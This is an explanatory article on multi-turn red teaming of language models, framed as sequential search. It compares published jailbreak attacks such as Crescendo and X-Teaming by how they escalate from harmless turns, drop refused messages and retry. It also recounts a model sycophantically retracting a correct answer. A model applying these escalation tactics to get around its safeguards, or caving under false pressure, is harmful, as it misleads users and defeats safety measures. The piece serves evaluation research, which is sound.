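# Adaptive multi-turn red teaming as a sequential search problem

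## Red teaming a language model over several turns

Red teaming means deliberately searching for inputs that make an AI model behave in unsafe or unwanted ways. The term comes from military and computer-security exercises in which a "red team" plays the attacker. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a structured search for flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled setting and with the system's developers. Most of the work concerns large language models, the programs that generate replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Red teamers often look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help it would normally refuse. In other exercises, they look for less obvious faults, such as agreeing with a false claim or forgetting something the user said earlier.

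The usual alternative to red teaming is a benchmark, a standard set of test questions given to every model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the main advantage of red teaming is that a red team can tailor its tests to the particular system. The report also warns that red teams can miss whole classes of risk. Their results also depend on who is on the team, what instructions the members have and how many rounds of attack they get.

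Developers red-team before release because they can still retrain the model, withhold it or add a filter. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document Anthropic published with the model, lists automated tests and red teaming by outside experts among its evidence on catastrophic risk. Red teaming continues after release, when far more people use the model than any company could hire as testers, and some of them want to misuse it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. Anthropic runs one for Mythos 5.1 and keeps rapid-response measures ready for new jailbreaks.

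### Target, tester and judge

Every red-teaming exercise has a target, a tester and a judge. The target is the model or system under test. The tester writes messages to it, and the judge decides whether a reply or a whole conversation counts as a failure. The tester and the judge can each be a person, a program or a model, and a human expert can do both jobs at once. In automated work, language models often do both. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best current practice mixes automated and manual attacks.

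The distinction between a model and a system matters when defining the target, because the same model can respond differently as part of a different system. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website than through the bare programming interface, in both single messages and longer conversations. The website adds a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that precedes every conversation, and this one includes safety instructions. The experts who red-teamed Mythos 5.1 for chemical and biological risks mostly worked with another kind of target, a version without the usual harmlessness safeguards, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do.

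*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, describes how the parts interact. The tester sends a message, and the target replies based on that message and the conversation so far. The judge scores the reply, and a control rule then determines whether to continue, rephrase the same turn, return to an earlier point, start over, or stop. A rule that maps the conversation so far to the next message or action is called a policy. The judge's score can therefore both guide the search and determine the final count of successes. A poor judge does more harm here than in an ordinary test because it can also misdirect the search.

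### A failure that takes more than one message

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*. The opening question to the target, Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights, was who won the men's singles at the 2021 Australian Open. The target correctly answered Novak Djokovic. The tester, itself a language model, objected that three sources disagreed, but offered no other name. The target apologised for the confusion and repeated that Djokovic had won. The tester then wrote that the official website of the men's tour named Alexander Zverev as the winner, and demanded an apology. This time the target wrote "I made a mistake", declared Zverev the champion and invented a score for a final against Djokovic.

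The model first answered correctly, then changed to a wrong answer after the user objected. The opening question alone didn't cause this failure, and an objection alone couldn't, because it needs an earlier answer to overturn. A judge that reads only the last reply would see the model admit an error and name the wrong champion, but would miss the earlier replies in which it had answered correctly. Researchers call this kind of failure sycophancy, the tendency of a model to side with the user against the evidence.

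*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested, on mostly small open models, the separate effects of saying an answer is wrong and of offering a replacement. A plausible wrong replacement turned many correct answers into that wrong one. A bare "I think that's wrong" made answers unstable without pushing them in any particular direction. The tennis conversation fits this, since only the second objection, the one that worked, included a name. Repetition also seems to matter. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three open models on questions each had shown it could answer, and in all three, several rounds of wrong opinion flipped more answers than one round did. The models differed a good deal in their response to pushback without any content, which flipped 38.6% of answers on Llama-3.1-8B, slightly more than a single stated wrong opinion (32.8%), but under 1%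 on Gemma-2-9B.

In the experiments in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed their answers in 4–11% of cases after a neutral "Are you sure?" and in 15–34% after an explicit false claim. A changed answer can also be a correction. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when a model has room to finish its reasoning, correcting its own errors after pushback becomes a larger effect than caving in. A judge therefore needs the true answer to tell a wrong retraction from a right correction. Huang and colleagues could use a simple text match for their sycophancy task only because the conversations began from answers already known to be correct.

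### Counting attempts and successes

A turn is one message from the tester and the target's reply. A query is one call to the target. A three-turn conversation like the tennis one takes three queries, and a five-turn conversation takes five, or seven if the tester retries the last turn twice. The budget is the limit on the search, measured in queries, turns, retries, restarts or money. Calls to the tester's and judge's models do not count as queries, though they still cost money.

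A strategy is a general approach to a conversation, not its exact wording. For example, a tester can phrase the strategy "dispute the answer, then cite an authority for a false one" in thousands of ways. Zhang and colleagues separate strategy from wording in their framework so that they can tell whether an attack succeeds because of a better strategy or better wording.

The most common headline figure is the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of test goals for which a method produced at least one judged failure within its budget. A goal is one specific thing to elicit, such as the retraction of one particular correct answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed. Success@K makes the budget explicit by reporting the share of goals for which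 the tester found a failure within K attempts, where an attempt here means one full conversation.

The difference can be large. Suppose a tester has ten goals and makes five attempts at each, fifty conversations in all, and the judge marks ten of the fifty as failures. The rate per attempt is 20%. The rate per goal depends on where those ten failures fall:

| Failures found at each of the ten goals | Rate per attempt | Success@5 |
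|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10/50 = 20% | 2/10 = 20% |
| 5, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10/50 = 20% | 5/10 = 50% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10/50 = 20% | 10/10 = 100% |

If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1% and K = 392, this is already 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, in which one method had 392 sampled replies per goal and the other had one. The reported success rates, 89% and 31%, therefore do not measure the same thing.

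Real data also show success rates growing with repeated trials. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 10,389 scripted conversations, written for 2,665 distinct harmful goals, against several models. On a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 26.6% of the scripts succeeded in one trial and 77.9% within ten, counting each script separately even when several shared a goal. If every script had the same 26.6% chance of success, ten independent trials would have raised the figure to about 95%. The shortfall suggests that the chances are very uneven, with some scripts working often and others hardly ever, so the formula alone can't safely convert a one-attempt rate into a ten-attempt rate.

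Those figures also depend on the judge, which was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. With Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as the judge, the one-trial rate on the same DeepSeek model was 83.3%. The attack's budget also affects the rate. When Zhang and colleagues cut the budget of one of the five attacks they compared from as many as fifty interactions to at most ten and forbade restarts, its success rate against GPT-5 dropped from 81.1% to 45.9%. An ASR is close to uninterpretable unless it is reported with the budget, the number of attempts and the judge.

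### Fixed and adaptive tests

In a fixed test, someone writes all the messages before testing begins, so the target's replies don't affect them. MultiBreak, for example, is a fixed test with two to six messages per conversation. In an adaptive test, the tester chooses messages based on earlier replies. The tester can adapt within a conversation, by responding to the last reply, or between conversations, by dropping a strategy that keeps failing. Some attacks adapt only between conversations. They follow a prepared sequence of messages and switch to another sequence when the judge detects no progress.

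The advantages of fixed tests are that every model receives the same messages, anyone can rerun them, and the number of queries is known in advance. But in a conversation, a fixed script can't adapt to the model's replies. The last message in the tennis example used the apology in the previous reply, so someone writing it beforehand would have had to guess that the model would apologize. When such a guess is wrong, the conversation can stop making sense.

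Fixed test sets also become less useful as models change. Their creators keep the messages that work on the models available at the time; Song and colleagues, for example, retained only scripts that had succeeded often enough against a panel of models. Developers then release models with different weaknesses, which the old scripts do not test. Huang and colleagues found that the success rates of one published set of sycophancy scripts had dropped close to zero on models released within a year, while an adaptive tester still found failures in the same models. A good score on an old set may therefore mean either that the model is sound or that the test is out of date.

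Some fixed tests stay effective longer than others, though. Huang and colleagues also tested whether models respect a preference that the user stated earlier in the conversation, such as a dietary restriction. The fixed conversations beat their best adaptive tester on three of the five models, succeeding 35–40% of the time against 20–25%. The set had only twenty conversations, so the margin amounts to three or four of them, but the result is still a reason not to assume that adaptive tests always do better.

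### Four things a tester may want

People run these searches for different ends, and a method that serves one of them well can be nearly useless for another.

The simplest aim of red teaming is to find one failure. A single conversation is enough to show that the behaviour can occur, so the tester can stop there. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), most exercises do stop as soon as harmful content appears.

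To find many kinds of failure, the tester has to abandon a strategy that works and use some of its budget on others that may not. Huang and colleagues trained their tester only to succeed, and in the sycophancy task it settled on a single pattern, indignantly claiming that the model had just said something wrong.

Estimating a failure rate requires conversations drawn from a defined population, such as the requests of ordinary users. A tester looking for failures deliberately goes outside that population, so the share of test conversations that end in failure is a poor estimate of how often users would encounter one.

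A bound on unseen failures is a claim about what failures remain after a search that may have found none. It is the hardest of the four claims to support when failures are rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 520 test prompts without a failure barely help distinguish a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts from one that fails once in 2,000.

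## The conversation as a sequential decision problem

Expressing those four aims as quantities that a search can optimise requires some notation, most of it from Zhang and colleagues. At turn t the tester sends a message q_t and the target returns a reply r_t. The history H_t is the list of all messages and replies up to and including turn t. Language models usually sample their replies at random, so r_t is a draw from a probability distribution that depends on H_(t−1) and q_t. The judge then produces a signal e_t, which may be a yes or no, a refusal flag or a score. The signal can depend on the latest reply alone or on the whole history, as it must for retractions.

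After each turn, the tester advances to q_(t+1), retries from H_(t−1) with a revised q_t, restarts from an earlier turn or an empty conversation, or stops. Discarded turns no longer appear in the target's context but still count as queries.

### The retraction example

In an invented example, the target has just answered a question correctly, and the tester has three turns to make it retract the answer. On each turn, the tester either expresses gentle doubt (D) or gives a false citation for a wrong answer (C). Of the eight possible paths, D-D-C ends in a retraction 30% of the time, and each of the other seven ends in one 2% of the time.

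A tester who picks paths at random gets a failure in (30% + 7 × 2%) / 8 = 5.5% of conversations. If the first move is D and the rest are random, the rate rises to (30% + 3 × 2%) / 4 = 9%, compared with 2% if the first move is C. D produces no failure itself, but opening with it makes a failure 4.5 times as likely as opening with C.

Measured rates suggest that 2% is realistic and 30% is high. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) pushed a wrong answer for three turns on eight models with reasoning switched off. The models ended up adopting it in 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts and 29.7% of those about hard logic puzzles. But most of the puzzle concessions came from models that could not solve the puzzle, and when a model could solve it, the rate was 3.5%. The style of pressure (repetition, an appeal to authority or an emotional plea)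 made almost no difference. Nearly all the conversations kept one style throughout, so the experiment did not test whether the order of different moves matters, as it does in the example.

With M possible moves at each of T turns, there are M^T paths. Ten moves over five turns give 100,000 paths, and trying each one once takes 500,000 queries. A tester who can return to a saved history needs fewer queries because many paths share their opening turns. With two moves and three turns, for example, trying all eight paths takes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 queries instead of 24. With ten moves and five turns, it still takes 111,110 queries.

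Even M^T undercounts the options of a tester who reads the replies. Suppose each reply is either wavering or firm. A complete rule for three turns then specifies one move for the first turn, two for the second (one per kind of reply) and four for the third. With two available moves, there are 2^7 = 128 possible rules. The retraction example avoids this complication by making the chance of failure depend only on the moves.

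Real messages can also be worded in countless ways. Huang and colleagues dealt with this by having their trained tester write a strategy first and then a message that carries it out. Shortening the conversation also shrinks the search, but it can miss failures that appear later. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) repeated the same pressure on GPT-4o for ten turns after a correct medical decision. The first change of answer typically came around turns four to six, which a three-turn search would not reach.

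### When the conversation is a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. It consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and rewards. Its defining condition, the Markov property, is that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

*Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) describes red teaming as a sequential decision problem. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the tester's next message, the transition is the target's random reply, and the reward is the judge's score. This makes the Markov property easy to satisfy, because the state includes everything either side has written. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) also includes the goal in the state. When the number of turns is limited,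 the state should also include how many remain, because a message that only sets up a later one is useless on the last turn.

The value of a state is the total reward a tester can expect from there on. Under the best possible play it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = r(s) + γ · max over q of E[V(s′)]

Here r(s) is the reward at the current state, q is the next message, s′ is the history after that message and its reply, and E is the average over possible replies. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the retraction example, with a reward of 1 for a failure at the end and no discount, the starting state has a value of 0.30. The value stays at 0.30 after D and D-D but drops to 0.02 after C. A good opening therefore has a higher value than a bad one even before any failure appears.

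The choice of reward needs care. Jao and Lampinen's value adds up the judge's scores over the turns with γ = 0.9, while their measure of an audit's success is its highest single score. The two can rank conversations differently. A conversation with twelve turns that each score 0.3 has a discounted sum of about 2.2, whereas an otherwise harmless conversation with one turn that scores 1 has a sum of at most 1. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, instead use the harmfulness of the target's reply minus that of the tester's own message, so that the tester earns nothing simply for writing something harmful.

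The full state can include more than the visible conversation. Zhang and colleagues assume a tester who cannot see the target's system prompt, safety classifiers or internal workings. If these affect the replies, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the tester must act on incomplete evidence about the state. For example, a refusal may come from the model itself or from a separate filter that blocked its reply, and the best next message may differ between the two cases.

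A hidden system prompt is easier to deal with if it never changes, because the same visible history still gives the same probabilities of each reply, and the tester can learn them from repeated conversations. If the hidden part varies, for example because a filter becomes stricter after several flagged messages from one account, two identical conversations can have different chances of failure. The tester can then at best keep a running estimate of the hidden part.

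### What a choice can change

Some searches don't need the full sequential model. In a plain bandit problem, a choice affects only its immediate reward, and the conditions stay the same for the next choice. In a contextual bandit, the conditions vary from one choice to the next and affect the rewards, but earlier choices don't change the conditions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a system that picks an advertisement to suit the web page a user is viewing. In a full sequential problem, each choice also changes the conditions for the next. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) treats this control over future conditions as the key difference between reinforcement learning and contextual bandits.

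Red teaming can take any of the three forms, depending on what counts as one choice. If the tester chooses a whole path and every conversation starts fresh, the retraction example is a plain bandit with eight options. If the questions also vary in how easy they are to check, and the tester's actions don't affect which question comes next, it is a contextual bandit. If the tester chooses one message at a time, it is a sequential problem.

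Applying a bandit method to single messages fails when the reward comes late. After the first turn of the retraction example, neither D nor C has earned any reward, so immediate reward gives no basis for choosing D. Belaire and colleagues make this criticism of earlier red-teaming methods. Treating whole paths as the options avoids the problem, but then a tester learns nothing about D-D-C from trying D-D-D, and the number of options grows as M^T. Bandit algorithms therefore suit short lists of complete strategies, while tree search and reinforcement learning are the usual tools for planning message by message.

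In this notation, adapting within a conversation means q_t depends on H_(t−1). Adapting between conversations means changing the policy, for example by opening with D more often because earlier conversations that began with D produced more failures.

Papers define "online" differently, so the same tester can be called online in one and offline in another. Zhang and colleagues call message-writing "online" when it takes account of the replies so far. Huang and colleagues use "online" only for methods that learn from the target's responses to the messages they are currently proposing, and they call a tester that only reads the earlier turns "offline".

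### Four objectives

With K conversations to spend, the four aims become four different objectives:

- To find one failure, maximise the probability that at least one of the K conversations fails.
- To find many kinds of failure, maximise the expected number of distinct kinds found. This equals the sum, over all kinds, of the probability that each turns up at least once.
- To estimate a failure rate, first define a population of conversations. If p is the true failure rate in that population and p̂ is the estimate, minimise the expected value of (p̂ − p)².
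- To bound the risk, find the smallest number U for which the claim "p is at most U" comes from a procedure that is right at least, say, 95% of the time.

The retraction example shows how much these can differ. Suppose that users take all eight paths equally often, so p = 5.5%, and that each path leads to a different kind of failure. One tester always uses D-D-C, while another divides its conversations equally among the eight paths.

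| Measure | Always D-D-C | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one failure, 8 conversations | 94% | 39% |
| Expected kinds of failure, 8 conversations | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Expected kinds of failure, 80 conversations | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| Typical error of the estimated rate, 80 conversations | 25 points | 2.3 points |
| 95% upper bound on p if all 80 conversations had been clean | 88% | 3.7% |

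Repeating D-D-C is the best way to find one failure. With only eight conversations, it also finds more kinds of failure on average than the equal-shares tester, which often finds nothing. By eighty conversations, it keeps finding the same failure. Its estimate of the rate stays about 25 points too high however long it continues, and if it found no failures, the other seven paths would still be untested. The table also overstates the D-D-C tester's performance, because a real tester would first have to use some of its conversations to find that path.

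Published results have the same limitation. On every target with a baseline for comparison, the adaptive red-teaming tool in *CART* (2026) found more failures than replaying a fixed set of tests did. *CART* warns in its conclusion that the results "do not estimate failure rates in real deployment".

Engineers who test aircraft and driverless cars separate similar goals. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods tend to settle on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored.

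*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues, more optimistically, that a method designed to estimate the probability of failure can accomplish all three tasks. The retraction example partly supports this. With eighty conversations split equally, the tester finds at least one failure more than 99% of the time, but with eight it usually finds none. A policy designed for estimation can therefore also find failures if the budget is large enough, but repeating D-D-C does not give a good estimate of p, however large the budget.

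A narrow search can still be good evidence about risk when the suspicion is specific. Kaur shows that a test's value as evidence depends on how well it discriminates between the hypotheses, not on its attack success rate. Suppose the developer has retrained the target and wants to know whether D-D-C still works 30% of the time or has dropped to 2% like the other paths. Ten clean D-D-C conversations are 29 times as likely if the rate has dropped as if it hasn't, while ten clean conversations on random paths are only 1.4 times as likely.

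### Adaptive stress testing

Engineers used sequential search to test aircraft systems before anyone applied the idea to chatbots. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots when aircraft are on course to collide. A program steered the random events in a flight simulator, step by step, towards the failure they were looking for, a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

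Lee and colleagues looked for the most likely path to failure rather than just any path, because failures are almost always reachable if the scenario is strange enough. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment. If x_t is the disturbance at step t, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's slow response, the search maximises the product of the probabilities of x_1, x_2 and so on, over paths that end in failure.

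The reward has three parts. A path that ends in failure gets a large bonus. A path that ends safely gets a penalty equal to the miss distance, a measure of how far it was from failing. Each step before the end adds the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the most likely failure has the highest total reward.

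Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that finding the most likely failure puts an upper bound on the probability of every other failure. The bound applies to each failure individually, so many rarer failures can still add up to a larger total risk. The paper also acknowledges that the search can get stuck on a failure that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall, in which case the bound is wrong.

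Aviation engineers can build a probability model of disturbances from data and expert knowledge, but there is no comparable model of everything a user might type to a language model. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the target model's own probabilities as a substitute, giving its tester more reward for text that the target rated as likely to come next. This favours natural-looking messages over gibberish, but the target's probabilities don't measure how often real users write such messages.

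The miss distance has no exact counterpart either. The distance between two aircraft can be measured in feet, but a judge's score for a reply that almost retracts depends on interpretation.

Returning to an earlier state also works differently. Lee and colleagues could not see or copy the internal state of ACAS X, so they reset the simulator and replayed the same random seeds, the numbers that determine its random events. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, explain that such replay requires a system that always responds identically to the same sequence of actions. A language model that samples its replies does not meet this requirement, but because its conversation is plain text, a tester with access to the programming interface can usually save a transcript and submit it again as the history, without having to reproduce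 the replies.

### What the framing assumes

This approach needs a target the tester can reset. The tester can return a bare model to an earlier point by resubmitting the transcript, but a product that remembers past chats may carry traces of one attempt into the next. If an agent has sent an email or deleted a file, the tester cannot restore the earlier state unless the agent was running in a simulated environment.

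The target also has to stay the same during the search. Corso and colleagues explicitly assume this for the systems they survey. But a company that runs a chatbot may update the model or block a newly discovered attack at any time. If a patch cuts the success rate of D-D-C from 30% to 2% halfway through the search, a tester that relies on past results will keep choosing D-D-C for a while, and its estimate of the success rate will combine results from two different targets.

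Finally, the search needs a judge whose errors are rare compared with the failures. Suppose the judge in the retraction example catches every real retraction but also flags 5% of the conversations without one. Under random testing, 5.5% of conversations are real failures and another 4.7% are false alarms, so nearly half of the reported failures are wrong. Retraction is one of the easier behaviours to judge. Yang and colleagues had two language models label every reply. Three human annotators agreed with the models' shared verdict on 118 of 120 sampled items.

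## Published multi-turn attacks compared under equal conditions

Several research groups have built automated attacks that search in this way. For their benchmark, MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues chose five of them as representative: Crescendo, Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming. All five work toward a harmful request over several turns instead of making it outright.

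MT-JailBench splits each attack into five components: the judge, the strategy, message generation, refinement (rewriting a message that failed) and flow control (the rule that picks the next step).

### The five attacks as search procedures

In Crescendo, from *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), the tester is a language model with a fixed instruction to start with harmless related questions and move gradually towards the goal. It writes each message after reading the latest reply. If the target refuses, the tester deletes the refused question from the conversation, keeps it in its own notes and tries a different one. Each run has up to ten rounds and up to ten deletions, and the tester makes ten independent runs for each goal.

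In *Chain of Attack* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024), the tester drafts several sequences of messages beforehand and picks one. It then steers the conversation by a similarity score, which measures how close a reply is in meaning to the goal. On every turn, the tester uses an extra query to send the same message without the earlier conversation. It moves to the next turn if the reply in context scores higher than both this context-free reply and the previous turn's reply. If the context seems to be lowering the score, it goes back a turn. Otherwise, it rewrites the message. The search ends when a yes-or-no judge reports success or the tester reaches the iteration limit.

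The similarity score is a rough estimate of a state's value, and it can mislead. In the retraction example, gentle doubt is the best opening even though it brings the reply no closer to a retraction, so a tester following this rule would keep rewriting that opening.

In *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the tester writes a series of escalating requests in advance, with twelve levels in the main experiments. After a refusal, the tester removes the refused request and checks the target's last reply that wasn't a refusal. If that reply fell short of its request, the tester asks the target to revise it to match the request. If the reply was adequate, the tester inserts an intermediate request. The tester makes three attempts per goal and uses 16 queries on average.

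ActorBreaker, from *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024), begins with "actors", meaning people, books or organisations connected with the goal. The tester picks three actors and, for each, writes both sides of a conversation of up to five messages. The method assumes that models trained on similar data will give similar replies. An optional step lets the tester soften a message that the target refuses, or switch to another actor if the target doesn't know the subject.

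*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a planning model to draft up to fifty plans, each with a persona, a context and an outline of the turns. A second model writes the messages as the conversation unfolds, and a judge scores every reply from 1 to 5. If the score falls, the tester rewrites the message up to four times; otherwise, the tester moves to the next turn. A plan that runs out early is extended, up to seven turns in all. The attack succeeds when a reply scores 5. If the plan ends without a 5, the tester starts again with another plan.

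Of the five attacks, only Crescendo and X-Teaming write their messages during the conversation. The other three write them beforehand and make repairs. All five follow one conversation at a time, unlike tree methods such as Tempest, which continue several branches at once. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack branching only if results from one conversation guide the choices in another. By that definition, Crescendo's ten independent runs are ten separate searches.

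### What the original papers reported

Three of the papers report tests of their own attack and some competing attacks on GPT-4o, using requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing jailbreaks. The last column gives MT-JailBench's results under its larger budget, with each attack scored by its own judge.

| Attack on GPT-4o | Ren and colleagues | Weng and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
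|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 62.0% | – | 46.0% | 74.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 18.8% | 1% | 17.5% | 92.5% |
| ActorBreaker | 84.5% | 53% | 84.5% | 64.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | – | 84% | – | 86.8% |
| X-Teaming | – | – | 94.3% | 87.9% |

In each of the first three columns, the paper's own attack comes first and Chain of Attack comes last, but in the fourth, Chain of Attack comes first. Results for one attack on one model range from 1% to 92.5%, a spread far too large to be chance. The papers used different subsets of HarmBench, different judges, different budgets and sometimes different versions of the attack, and any of these differences could explain the spread.

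### The effect of budget and judge

MT-JailBench runs all five attacks on the same 159 HarmBench behaviours. Qwen-2.5-32B writes the tester's messages in every attack, and conversations last at most five turns. The larger budget allows an attack up to 50 interactions, including retries, where an interaction is one message to the target and its reply. The smaller budget allows 10 interactions, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts.

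There are three judges. Crescendo, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming share a five-point scale, while Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door each have a yes-or-no judge of their own. The stricter count requires all three to agree. The results for GPT-5 were:

| Attack on GPT-5 | Own judge, 50 interactions | Own judge, 10 | All judges, 50 | All judges, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
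| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

With both controls in place, X-Teaming ranks first on GPT-5, and Crescendo moves from last to second. On the other three main targets (GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models), Crescendo ranks first and X-Teaming second, with 67.3% and 59.8% respectively on GPT-4o. All four targets date from 2025 or earlier, so these percentages are weak evidence of how well the attacks work on the newest models.

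The gap between the top two attacks is also small. On GPT-5 it is 40 goals to 29, or about one and a half standard errors if the goals are treated as independent. The evidence that these two attacks beat the other three is stronger than the evidence about which of the two is better.

Crescendo's results held steady under the smaller budget because it had no fresh starts to lose in this comparison. For the larger budget, Zhang and colleagues list five actors for ActorBreaker and ten strategies for X-Teaming, but only extra retries within a turn for Crescendo. The smaller budget therefore took away the other two attacks' fresh starts. In their own tests, Crescendo's inventors gave it ten fresh starts per goal, which made a large difference.

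Requiring the judges to agree lowered Foot-in-the-Door's success rate by 59 points, while the smaller budget lowered it by only 6. The two yes-or-no judges gave similar success rates for most attacks, but on Foot-in-the-Door's conversations, the rate from the Chain of Attack judge was less than half the rate from Foot-in-the-Door's own judge. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed alongside an attack may be overfitted to it.

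### Message writing and lists of strategies

Zhang and colleagues started with Crescendo against GPT-4o and swapped in components from the other attacks to find out which ones matter. Replacing its message generator lowered the success rate substantially, while refinement and flow control had moderate effects. This is compatible with controlled tests by Li and colleagues, in which success depended more on how deliberately the attack's aim was organised across turns than on matched increases in context length or queries.

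The swaps are weaker evidence about flow control. Zhang and colleagues had to simplify the components to make them interchangeable, and they replaced Chain of Attack's return to an earlier turn with a plain retry. The experiment therefore can't show how much going back to an earlier turn helps.

They then combined Crescendo's message generator with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. With 20 interactions and no restarts, the hybrid outperformed both original attacks on 19 of 21 models, some of them from early 2026. On GPT-5 it reached 38.7%, compared with 25.2% for Crescendo and 32.7% for X-Teaming. The two exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, where Crescendo alone did better. This experiment used only the five-point judge, so there are no results for the hybrid under the stricter count.

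X-Teaming's attack success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 3.1%. Rahman and colleagues had reported 96.2% on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they used fifty plans, ten turns and a different test set, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much Anthropic's models improved.

Zhang and colleagues also examined whether a tester needs a list of different strategies. Earlier results from Rahman and colleagues suggested so. Against a Llama model with extra multi-turn safety training, X-Teaming's success rate rose from 70.7% with ten plans to 97.6% with forty, but forty plans also mean four times as many attempts. To separate the effect of different strategies from that of more attempts, Zhang and colleagues ran X-Teaming's generator with a new strategy each time and Crescendo's with the same strategy each time, relying on random sampling for variety. They kept refinement and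 flow control identical. Crescendo's generator broke most of its goals within the first few runs, X-Teaming's caught up gradually, and their totals were similar after fifteen runs.

Repeated sampling of one strategy can thus rival a list of strategies in the number of goals broken. Part of the reason may be that conversations converge. X-Teaming's opening messages varied more than Crescendo's, but averaged over all turns the two were about equally varied. The experiment did not count kinds of failure, so a list could still help a tester who wants to find many of them.

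### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues give a general argument about comparisons like these. It has four premises:

1. A success rate is an estimate. It comes from particular goals and replies, and people use it to draw conclusions about a wider population of goals, attacked under stated conditions.
2. Anyone who calls one attack stronger, or one model safer, is comparing the underlying probabilities of success and not just the observed percentages.
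3. Those probabilities must be comparable quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues call this conceptual coherence.
4. Each observed rate must be a valid measurement of its probability. The goals must really be harmful, and the judge must apply the intended definition of success.

They conclude that a comparison is meaningful if the third and fourth premises hold, and that many published comparisons fail at least one. They liken these to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one, a mismatch that a larger sample wouldn't fix.

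Anyone who wants to draw a general conclusion will find the first two premises hard to dispute. They don't rule out a purely descriptive report of one experiment, which needs no such justification.

Crescendo's results show why the third premise matters. In the same set of conversations with GPT-4, its success rate was 56.2% averaged over ten runs, but 98.0% if one success in ten runs was enough. Chain of Attack scored 22.0% on both measures because the researchers used its default settings and did not repeat it ten times. Comparing 98.0% with 22.0% would therefore give Crescendo ten tries and Chain of Attack one.

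Repetition alone can be a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, a model with a reputation for caution. They sampled 50 replies to each request at a high temperature, which makes replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, with a somewhat different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that any attack scored on its best result from K tries have to beat K repetitions of the plain request.

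Under MT-JailBench's smaller budget, all five attacks have the same limits, which largely satisfies the third premise. The comparison therefore shows only which attack does best with ten interactions and no restarts. A different budget could produce a different ranking, and each ranking could be correct for its own budget.

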